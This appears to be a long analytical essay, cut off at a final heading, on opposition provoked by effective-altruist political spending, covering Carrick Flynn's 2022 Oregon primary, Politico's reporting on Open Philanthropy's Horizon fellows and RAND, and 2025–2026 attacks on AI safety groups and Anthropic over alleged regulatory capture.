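The local press was suspicious from the start. Eight days after the first advertising purchase, Monahan's *A Super PAC Continues to Spend Big on the New Congressional Seat* (2022) suggested that Bankman-Fried cared more about taxes and cryptocurrency regulation than about the issues in the advertisements. Bankman-Fried did not answer VanderHart's questions about his motives, and Flynn said that he and Bankman-Fried had never spoken. In April, Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022) reported that Flynn had voted in only two of the past 30 elections.

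Flynn's rivals were angry but mostly kept their complaints private. One rival, the engineer Matt West, filed an election complaint in March alleging that Flynn had given the super PAC special access to campaign footage, which Flynn's campaign denied. By April 11 Protect Our Future had reported spending almost $5 million on Flynn, and no outside group had responded with comparable spending.

That day, news broke that House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, was buying about $1 million of advertising for Flynn. The group exists to help Democrats beat Republicans and rarely takes sides in a primary. Six of Flynn's eight rivals condemned the decision in a joint statement and held a press event the next day. The East Oregonian covered the event in *Democratic rivals say Oregon’s new congressional district is not for sale*. Oregon senator Jeff Merkley called the group's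 involvement "flat-out wrong."

House Majority PAC suggested that Flynn had the best chance of winning in November but did not explain why. His rivals suspected a deal. On April 20 a disclosure showed that Bankman-Fried had given the group $6 million. No known evidence proves an explicit deal, but Willamette Week later wrote that the prospect of much larger donations had persuaded Pelosi to support Flynn.

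On April 25, CHC BOLD PAC (2022), the campaign arm of the Hispanic members of Congress, announced $1 million of advertising for Salinas. The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus throws $1 million into disputed Oregon primary* called this a "tit-for-tat" response to House Majority PAC. BOLD PAC had recruited Salinas before Protect Our Future began spending, so it would have given her some support anyway. But it did not always spend heavily for its preferred candidates. In a 2020 California primary, a Latina candidate faced a better-funded rival whom party leaders supported, and BOLD PAC chose not to make the race a national fight. The group's chairman, Representative Ruben Gallego, said after the Oregon vote that House Majority PAC had "overplayed their hand" by assuming BOLD PAC would not respond.

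The order of events suggests that BOLD PAC was responding more to the party's money than to Bankman-Fried's. People had complained when Protect Our Future spent almost $5 million, but when House Majority PAC spent about $1 million, BOLD PAC responded within two weeks by spending roughly the same amount. BOLD PAC objected to party leaders spending against a Latina candidate, and had an older complaint that they spent too little on Hispanic voters. However, if Bankman-Fried's $6 million gift helped bring House Majority PAC into the race, he indirectly provoked this opposition.

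West's campaign responded directly to Bankman-Fried's money by publishing a private poll that showed Flynn ahead, in the hope of attracting outside spending. The campaign's manager warned that Bankman-Fried would win only "if no one fights back," according to Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency-Backed Democratic Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Leads Race, Opposing Campaign Poll Found* (2022).

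Protect Our Future did not hold back in response. It spent more than half of its money for Flynn after the joint protest, and in the last week it paid for the advertisements attacking Salinas.

### The result and the cost per vote

Salinas won 36.8 percent of the vote and Flynn 18.4 percent, according to the official *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* (2022). The table compares the four candidates with the most money behind them, using figures mainly from ProPublica's *Oregon's 6th District House Race*.

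| Candidate | Votes | Share | Campaign and outside spending | Per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | 26,101 | 36.8% | At most about $4.4 million | At most about $170 |
| Carrick Flynn | 13,052 | 18.4% | $14.3 million | About $1,100 |
| Cody Reynolds | 7,951 | 11.2% | $2.7 million | About $340 |
| Matt West | 5,658 | 8.0% | $1.3 million | About $236 |

Protect Our Future's advertising cost $873 for each vote Flynn received. The table also counts spending by Justice Unites Us, House Majority PAC and Flynn's campaign. The Salinas figure is an upper limit, because it counts everything her campaign had raised by mid-October, five months after the primary. It also includes about $1.6 million of outside support, the total given in The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus takes a victory lap after underdog win in Oregon* (2022). ProPublica puts BOLD PAC's primary spending at $1.0 million rather than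 $1.4 million.

These averages don't show what each additional dollar bought. Flynn would surely have received some votes without the super PAC, so each vote its advertising gained must have cost more than the average.

### How far the money hurt Flynn

No known poll predates the advertising, so the support won by the first advertisements cannot be measured. The earliest known poll, which West's campaign commissioned, ran from March 21 to 25. Flynn had 18 percent, his three nearest rivals had 6 percent each, and 37 percent of voters were undecided. This was a strong position for an unknown candidate, and the most likely explanation is the $3.7 million that Protect Our Future had already reported spending.

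A poll for Salinas in early May put her at 18 percent and Flynn at 14 percent, within the margin of error. MacKenzie, in *Will candidate Carrick Flynn’s $8M do the trick?*, reports that Salinas led by 39 to 23 percent among the few who had already voted. Flynn's final share was almost exactly what he had polled in March, although Protect Our Future had spent another $6.8 million promoting him since then, while Salinas gained about 31 points. The later advertising evidently failed to win over undecided voters, although it may have kept some supporters from leaving. Rival campaigns paid for both polls, so small differences between them mean little.

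Dislike of the money may explain some of this. A poll cited on the Effective Altruism Forum found that 26 percent of the district's voters viewed Flynn unfavorably, compared with 7 percent for Salinas. But Flynn had other problems. Environmental groups condemned him after he told an interviewer that spotted owl protections made him angry because they had taken away people's livelihoods. His voting record would have been awkward for any candidate. A political scientist quoted by MacKenzie said the record made people ask why anyone would spend $7 million or $8 million on someone with so little connection to the district. The spending gave reporters and voters a reason to look harder at weaknesses they might have ignored in a minor candidate.

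Protect Our Future's other races suggest that Bankman-Fried's support alone was not enough to defeat a candidate. The super PAC spent more than $900,000 on each of nine candidates in 2022. Seven of them entered or returned to Congress the following January, including Lucy McBath of Georgia, for whom it spent $1.9 million, and Jasmine Crockett of Texas, for whom it spent $1.4 million. Valerie Foushee, for whom it spent about $1 million, won her North Carolina primary on the day Flynn lost. The two who lost were Flynn and Adam Hollier, a Michigan state senator.

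The comparison cannot show whether the amount of money or his own record hurt Flynn. Each of the other eight received less than a fifth as much as he did. Most had held office, although Maxwell Frost, a 25-year-old organizer in Florida, won without having done so. Protect Our Future may also have chosen several of these candidates because they were already likely to win.

### The argument within effective altruism

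*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, the first long assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared just after the vote and was fairly optimistic. It argued that Flynn had done well to come second of nine, and that a candidate with local political experience could have won. It described the cryptocurrency connection as a bigger handicap than expected but doubted that the amount spent was the main problem, because voters probably react similarly to $1 million and $10 million. It also noted that opponents and reporters had attacked cryptocurrency and big money rather than effective altruism.

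A local Democratic organizer replied that Flynn was still a mystery despite as many as three advertisements in an hour of television. She counted fewer than ten contributions to him from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas. She thought the donors would have done more for pandemic prevention by approaching Salinas. She also objected to the attack advertisements. Other readers checked one that called Salinas a drug company lobbyist and found that a pharmacy benefits company had been one of her 11 lobbying clients in 2014 and had later given her campaign $250. Several called the advertisement misleading.

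The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued in the same discussion that Flynn had been unlucky. He said BOLD PAC had intervened because Salinas was its only good chance that year to add a Hispanic Democrat to the House, and that a different opponent might not have found such an ally. Another commenter cited the dates of the spending as evidence that BOLD PAC was reacting to House Majority PAC. They may both be partly right, since BOLD PAC was interested in Salinas before the money arrived but decided to spend so much on her after House Majority PAC intervened. The commenter also doubted that a late purchase of about $1.5 million could explain a two-to-one defeat, which is a good reason not to treat BOLD PAC's response as the main cause.

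*Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* compared the result with a 2017 study of primaries by the political scientist Adam Bonica. The study's model would have predicted about an 85 percent chance of winning for Flynn, given his share of the money. The post suggested that early money helps a candidate become viable but that a huge sum adds little after that. It also acknowledged that donors often choose likely winners, which makes money look more effective than it is.

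The campaign may have made the movement less candid. One donor and volunteer admitted keeping quiet about Flynn's bad press and lack of local support, partly for fear that reporters would pick up the criticism. Prospective donors on the forum therefore heard less about his weaknesses than they should have.

In July, *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* argued that the larger risk was still to come. Effective altruism had no organized enemies, the post said, but running candidates would create some by giving every opponent a reason to attack the movement. According to the post, cryptocurrency had been an easier target in Oregon, and rivals may have held back because they hoped to work with Protect Our Future's allies later, so the race did not show that effective altruism was politically harmless.

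Some donors drew a narrower lesson. In *Coming Around To Political Donations*, jefftk (2026) wrote that Flynn lost "not for lack of funding" and that donors should check early whether a candidate appeals to voters. He gave to candidates again before the 2026 elections, including one in the New York race where both AI camps spent money.

### After the collapse of FTX

In May 2022, Bankman-Fried suggested that he might spend $1 billion on the 2024 elections, but by the autumn he had largely stopped giving to Democrats' general election campaigns. Willamette Week's *Outside Spending Dominates in Oregon’s Congressional Swing Districts* (2022) reported that national Democrats had to pay for races where they had expected his help, including Salinas's. She won the seat in November.

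FTX filed for bankruptcy three days after that election. The staff of the FTX Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried had financed work on pandemics and AI safety, had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money for political donations, among other things.

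During the Oregon primary in the spring of 2022, critics had accused a billionaire of buying influence for his industry. After the collapse, they could make the much more serious charge that he had spent stolen money and used talk of pandemics as cover for a fraud. The fraud does not prove that the concern about pandemics was insincere. Flynn had worked on pandemics for years before the super PAC existed, and Gabe Bankman-Fried's group had lobbied on little else. But the fraud gave people who distrusted effective altruism a strong reason to doubt its donors' stated motives, and the concealed gift to Justice Unites Us made those doubts harder to answer.

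The fraud would have hurt the causes Bankman-Fried funded even if he had never supported a candidate. Grantees would still have lost their money and had to explain where it came from, so this damage was not provoked opposition in the usual sense. But his election spending created a public record tying him to pandemic prevention and to an attempt to win a seat in Congress. When reporters examined effective altruism's influence in Washington the following year, they already had an example of its money in politics, and its best-known donor was facing trial.

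## Reporting on effective-altruist money in Washington, 2023 and 2024

The most influential of these reporters was Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico. His first long article on the subject, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, appeared on October 13, 2023, during Bankman-Fried's trial. It was about a different donor, Open Philanthropy, which was paying for research at think tanks and for specialists who worked inside congressional offices and federal agencies. The article described no advertisements or election spending. If opponents react mainly to conspicuous spending, Open Philanthropy's should have drawn little opposition.

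### What Politico reported

Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had "effectively created in 2022." Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

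The fellowship made the headline, but it was the smallest of the Open Philanthropy grants for which Politico gave a figure.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019 | $55 million |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million |
| First cohort of fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | $5.2 million |
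| RAND Corporation, for AI | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND Corporation, for biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |

RAND is a large think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both RAND grants at his own discretion. He had founded CSET and then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, where Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had worked with him. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of another donor's policy network. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the document was unfinished.

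On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for that section. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, later pointed out in a letter to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel six weeks before Biden signed it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

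RAND evidently influenced the order, but the overlap does not show that every shared idea came from RAND. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND research center, said in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that the provisions on protecting models from theft repeated commitments the White House had announced months earlier. He also objected to the article's "conspiratorial tone," since RAND exists to advise policymakers.

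### How the fellowship worked

Open Philanthropy began the program under its own name. It awarded $2,869,940 for the first cohort in January 2022 (Open Philanthropy, 2022). Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants until they had a legal entity that could pay the fellows directly.

Horizon recruits people with technical knowledge, trains them in policymaking, and helps them find a host. A recent notice from Rutgers University describes ten weeks of part-time remote training and says applicants need no policy experience. Placements last one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. The host office gets a specialist it could not otherwise afford and directs the fellow's daily work.

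Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for placements in both Congress and federal agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) describes the act more narrowly, as a way for outside organizations to pay some executive branch officials. The House and Senate set their own rules for fellows in members' offices. Critics called the arrangement improper, but none of those Politico quoted said it broke the law.

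Under the act, the government sometimes bears the cost instead of the outside organization. When CSET's Ben Buchanan joined the White House this way, Georgetown University kept paying him and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, saw advantages in the program, but warned in 2022 that the government lacked complete data on how often agencies used it. This made it hard even for a senator to find out how many AI officials had outside salaries, or who paid them.

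### Outside pay for public staff

The most direct charge was conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the source of the money. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC placing foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a nominally separate foundation.

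Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals." He said that Horizon did not send fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI, and that fellows disagreed about its dangers. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Both pointed out that other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also paid for congressional technology fellows. That December, Bordelon reported that Google and Microsoft were among the funders of congressional staff working on AI.

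The evidence on screening is mixed. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks." The same document said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later web page left out the statement about shared interest.

A fellow can also help a cause without taking instructions from anyone. Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that educating lawmakers works well because it builds trust without asking them to support or oppose a bill. He was describing lobbyists, but a knowledgeable colleague in the next office surely has at least as good a chance to build trust.

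Horizon and Open Philanthropy had a weaker answer on disclosure. Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. Publishing those figures would have met most of Skaggs's requests, though it would not have satisfied Stretton.

### Neglect of present harms

Several of the critics cited by Politico wanted more AI regulation, but of a different kind. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concerns about catastrophe "speculative science fiction." He thought Congress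 might act on AI only once before losing interest, so time spent on remote dangers would leave less for existing ones.

RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. CSET said some of its researchers emphasized current harms, and Levine said many of Open Philanthropy's AI grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe.

Venkatasubramanian's argument is reasonable, but Congress's later actions offer little support for it. Congress adopted neither a licensing system nor a broad civil rights law for AI, so one did not displace the other. The network also had not persuaded all of its sympathizers. Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, said in early 2024 that he would need to know the specific threat before acting, according to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter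 #35*. It is harder to tell whether lawmakers would have focused more on present harms if Open Philanthropy had spent less money.

Some of these critics had already begun to organize by late September 2023, when Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing on AI and civil rights at the Capitol. Bordelon described their efforts as a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network, though Raji thought they were far behind it in money and coordination. If Bordelon was right, this is one of the few signs in the case that opponents organized in response to advocates' money rather than a bill. But those groups had worked on civil rights and consumer protection for decades, and would have had plenty to say about AI anyway.

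### Benefit to the leading AI companies

The third charge was that rules against catastrophic risk would protect the companies that already led the industry. Raji said few companies could meet the terms of a licensing system, so it would entrench the largest. Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of them. It had made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic, another leading AI developer, in 2021. An Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, and Matheny had just joined a trust that would help choose the company's board.

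Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones, which were building less dangerous systems. He said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said it "looks like picking winners."

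Levine and Raji may both be right, about different companies. A rule that covers only the largest models spares a small startup but raises costs for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Alstott's proposal was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, which would probably have meant fewer competitors. This doesn't show that the motive was profit, because people who think a technology could kill everyone would want few organizations to have it even if they had no financial stake.

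Moskovitz's promise addressed the suspicion that he wanted to get richer, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. According to the Washington Examiner, in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

### Scrutiny of the federal AI Safety Institute

The first official action came on December 14, 2023, two months after Bordelon's first article, when three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute that could fund outside research. The letter, quoted in Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and were not revised in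 response to expert criticism. The members asked for a briefing on how NIST would award grants. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reports that a planned partnership with RAND particularly concerned them.

Politico's December article about RAND and the executive order came out a day or two after the letter, so it cannot have prompted the letter. The October article, which described RAND's grants, could have contributed. But the members' main complaint was about scientific quality, and that complaint would apply to weak research regardless of who funded it.

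Three of the signers, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, supported the institute and in February 2024 asked for another $10 million to establish it, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Valerie Foushee also signed the letter, although her 2022 primary campaign had benefited from about $1 million of Bankman-Fried's money. Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) announced the letter the next day.

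The research group Data & Society soon cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) as evidence that AI safety methods lacked scientific validity, and urged NIST to develop methods that protected people's rights.

The dispute over an appointment at the institute is harder to assess. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees had threatened to resign over the expected hiring of Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on making language models behave as intended. Two anonymous sources said staff feared his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for tasks the executive order had set, including work on chemical,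 biological and nuclear risks, but said he understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive.

Politico's reporting probably contributed to this story. In December, VentureBeat's reporter had admitted missing the links between effective altruism and a RAND study of AI security until reading Bordelon's work. But the story's two unnamed sources are thin evidence of a revolt. Readers of *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about whether the article justified its headline, and one questioned whether the sources worked at NIST. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano in April anyway. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* described the staff opposition as a rumor.

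### How opponents of regulation used the story

Four days after Politico's first article, Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) presented the fellowships as another way for Silicon Valley to influence the government. She mentioned them alongside the nearly $69 million that five large technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. The grant for the first cohort of fellows was about 4 percent of that sum. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* later presented RAND's funding and Christiano's appointment as parts of one story about effective altruists gaining power.

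On July 1, 2024, Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the National Science Foundation for the names and duties of staff whose salaries came from outside the agency. He sent similar requests to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department and the Federal Trade Commission. His letter to the foundation raised the concern that fellows were serving their funders, citing Bordelon's October article (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Relying on a New York Post story, Cruz also accused Moskovitz of paying the salaries of AI staff at the National Security Council and two departments.

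In September Cruz wrote to RAND, asking it to explain its part in the executive order and name the employees who had worked on it. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Later that year he asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He invoked the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which state attorneys general later cited against climate groups.

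Cruz would almost certainly have opposed the order even without the funding. He argued that its reporting rules would discourage innovation and protect established companies, and he told RAND that the administration wanted to use AI regulation to restrict speech. The funding gave him another argument and some new targets. This kind of argument was not new, and his July letter also cited Politico's 2022 reports on Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who had paid for science staff in the Biden administration.

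Technology investors had made a similar case before Bordelon's series began. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that some people warned about AI because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them to, and that some AI executives wanted regulation to shut out competitors. Politico later published names and dollar amounts that fit these suspicions, but it is unclear how much Andreessen used them. Arguments about donors came up again in the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and the White House adviser David Sacks made them prominent in 2025.

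The reporting therefore mostly gave existing opponents an argument. The critics on the left in Bordelon's reporting already disagreed with Open Philanthropy about which harms mattered, and those on the right already disliked regulation. Both groups said that rich donors were helping large AI companies, but this did not make them allies, because Raji wanted rules that dealt with current harms and Cruz wanted fewer rules.

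Cruz's choice of targets is the best evidence that the press coverage added to the opposition. An opponent concerned only with the order's contents would have had little reason to ask who paid RAND's researchers or the National Science Foundation's temporary staff. Those inquiries were official action against advocates and their allies, and they probably would not have taken that form without the coverage. No comparable evidence links the coverage to a new organization or a larger lobbying budget. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Republicans had promised to do so because they saw it as a burden on innovation.

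### Horizon's later growth

Horizon kept growing despite this. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the cost of the first cohort. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Horizon had become less dependent on its first funder, but $14 million of that total came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both are large sponsors of donor-advised funds, so outsiders could not trace almost half of Horizon's money to the original donors.

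Republican offices kept taking fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated many of the 2023 charges for a conservative audience. It counted placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had also recruited fellows. The article pointed to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. It did not establish that the fellow had worked on the bill, and Horizon said host offices alone decided what fellows did.

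Demand for technical staff probably explains much of this. Cruz once said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI, a remark that Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* cites in recommending that donors fund the program. A senator who needs an AI specialist has little reason to reject one because of a donor few voters have heard of.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service reported in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, that it had made more than 80 full-time placements since 2022, including some in the White House. It said another 35 fellows were in training for 2026, its largest cohort so far. In summer 2026 it was recruiting for 2027 and still offering placements in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in* (2026).

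## Attacks on AI safety groups over their funding, 2025 and 2026

Politico's 2023 articles had linked Open Philanthropy's grants to the people advising Congress about AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed the same donor's money for Americans' distrust of AI. He argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to frighten them. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on a researcher's map of the funders and on an international poll. In the poll, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Sacks attributed the American figure to "propaganda money."

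### The map behind the $1 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, made the map. It covers hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs concerned with existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Open Philanthropy is by far the largest donor on her list. She concludes that the movement was built from the top down and has no real grassroots.

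An earlier version of her count appeared in Techdirt's *2023*. Using funders' websites and public lists of grants, she estimated that effective altruist funders had given this work half a billion dollars since 2014. If the later total also starts in 2014, the donors gave roughly $90 million a year on average. Some of that money may never have reached anyone, because lists of grants can include those that Bankman-Fried's fund promised but could not pay after FTX collapsed.

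The $1 billion covers efforts to study the risk and to reduce it, so it combines technical research with political advocacy. For example, Open Philanthropy had made large grants to OpenAI and the research center CSET, and neither was running a campaign to frighten the public. Sacks made much the same mistake as the 2013 headline about $1 billion in spending against climate action by treating everything a large group of organizations received as the budget of a single campaign.

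Even if the donors had spent all of it on persuasion, it would have come to about $3 per American over more than a decade. Weiss-Blatt's argument about the press is stronger. She says the money helped turn people who predicted catastrophe into media heroes and policy advocates. That is plausible, since Ploughshares probably also influenced coverage of the Iran agreement mostly by funding the experts whom reporters call.

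### Why people distrust AI

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could bring enormous benefits but also posed "unprecedented risks," and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. The foundation said it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, answered Sacks more directly. He said most people worried about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talked about.

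Weiss-Blatt's own 2023 count supports him on this point, because it left out grants for work on the labor market, fairness, privacy and disinformation. If people distrust AI because it might take their jobs, the money she counted did not pay for the message that worried them.

The poll that Sacks cited cannot settle the matter, because China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, any of which could affect how people see a new technology. A fairer test would be to compare the United States with other democracies where these donors have spent little, and to ask people the reasons for their views.

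Later polling makes Adelstein's objection less complete. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Most Americans now share the donors' main worry to some degree, whatever else they fear. But the figure doesn't show where that worry came from. By then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also warning the public, and people may find a warning from someone who sells the product more convincing than one from a nonprofit.

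### The attacks of September 2026

Those warnings led to a second round of attacks. After several AI leaders urged slower development, Trump called fears of AI a hoax, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism." Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Sacks, who had left his White House post, repeated his claim about the Doomer Industrial Complex. On September 15, Fox News published Mizell's *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (2026), which covered accusations that Moskovitz's network was behind a coordinated campaign.

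The timing suggests that the policy was the trigger. Sacks had made the same claim about the donors ten months earlier, but the desire to slow down among people running AI companies was new. Money may also have contributed, because Mizell also reported that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) was considering a $1 billion push on AI. But there is no known evidence that opponents used this plan to raise money, the way the coal industry had used Al Gore's announced budget.

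Forlini suggests that public worry grew after the administration began its attacks. A single poll is weak evidence for that, and the AI leaders' own statements would be enough to explain any increase. Still, the attacks evidently did not end the worry.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, a month before he described the Doomer Industrial Complex, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture occurs when a company gets regulators to serve its interests rather than the public's. He also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) recorded in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

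The dispute seems to have grown out of SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. It requires some developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic preferred a federal standard and backed a state law only because Congress was slow to act. He also argued that simple rules could include thresholds to protect startups.

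Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a longer reply a week later. He complained of inaccurate claims about the company's positions and said he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that policy should maximize AI's helpful uses and minimize harmful ones. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys." Hoffman's firm had invested in the company, as Nolan (2025) notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

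SB 53 is weak evidence of capture. Publishing a safety plan costs a large company little and would not stop a competitor from building a better model, and Anthropic has to follow the law too. Reed Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the disagreement was about the nature of the technology. But people can profit from a rule they sincerely believe in. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator who wants much stronger action on AI, who said that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried and that the company still benefits from presenting safety as a solvable problem.

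The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against the legislation Amodei outlined in November 2026. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks again called the proposal regulatory capture. The waiting period would bind whichever company was ahead and give its competitors time to catch up. The power to block training could instead protect the leader, because a government might use it against a company trying to catch up.

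Critics had begun to treat Anthropic and the AI safety charities as one, which created a problem for donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested early in Anthropic. By April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting the accusation that safety groups promoted regulation that would favor the company. Anthropic answered that all AI companies, including itself, needed more scrutiny, and Coefficient Giving declined to comment. In September the Washington Examiner ran Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026). A group that has never spoken to Anthropic may now have to explain why its donor also invested in one of the richest companies in the industry.

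### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

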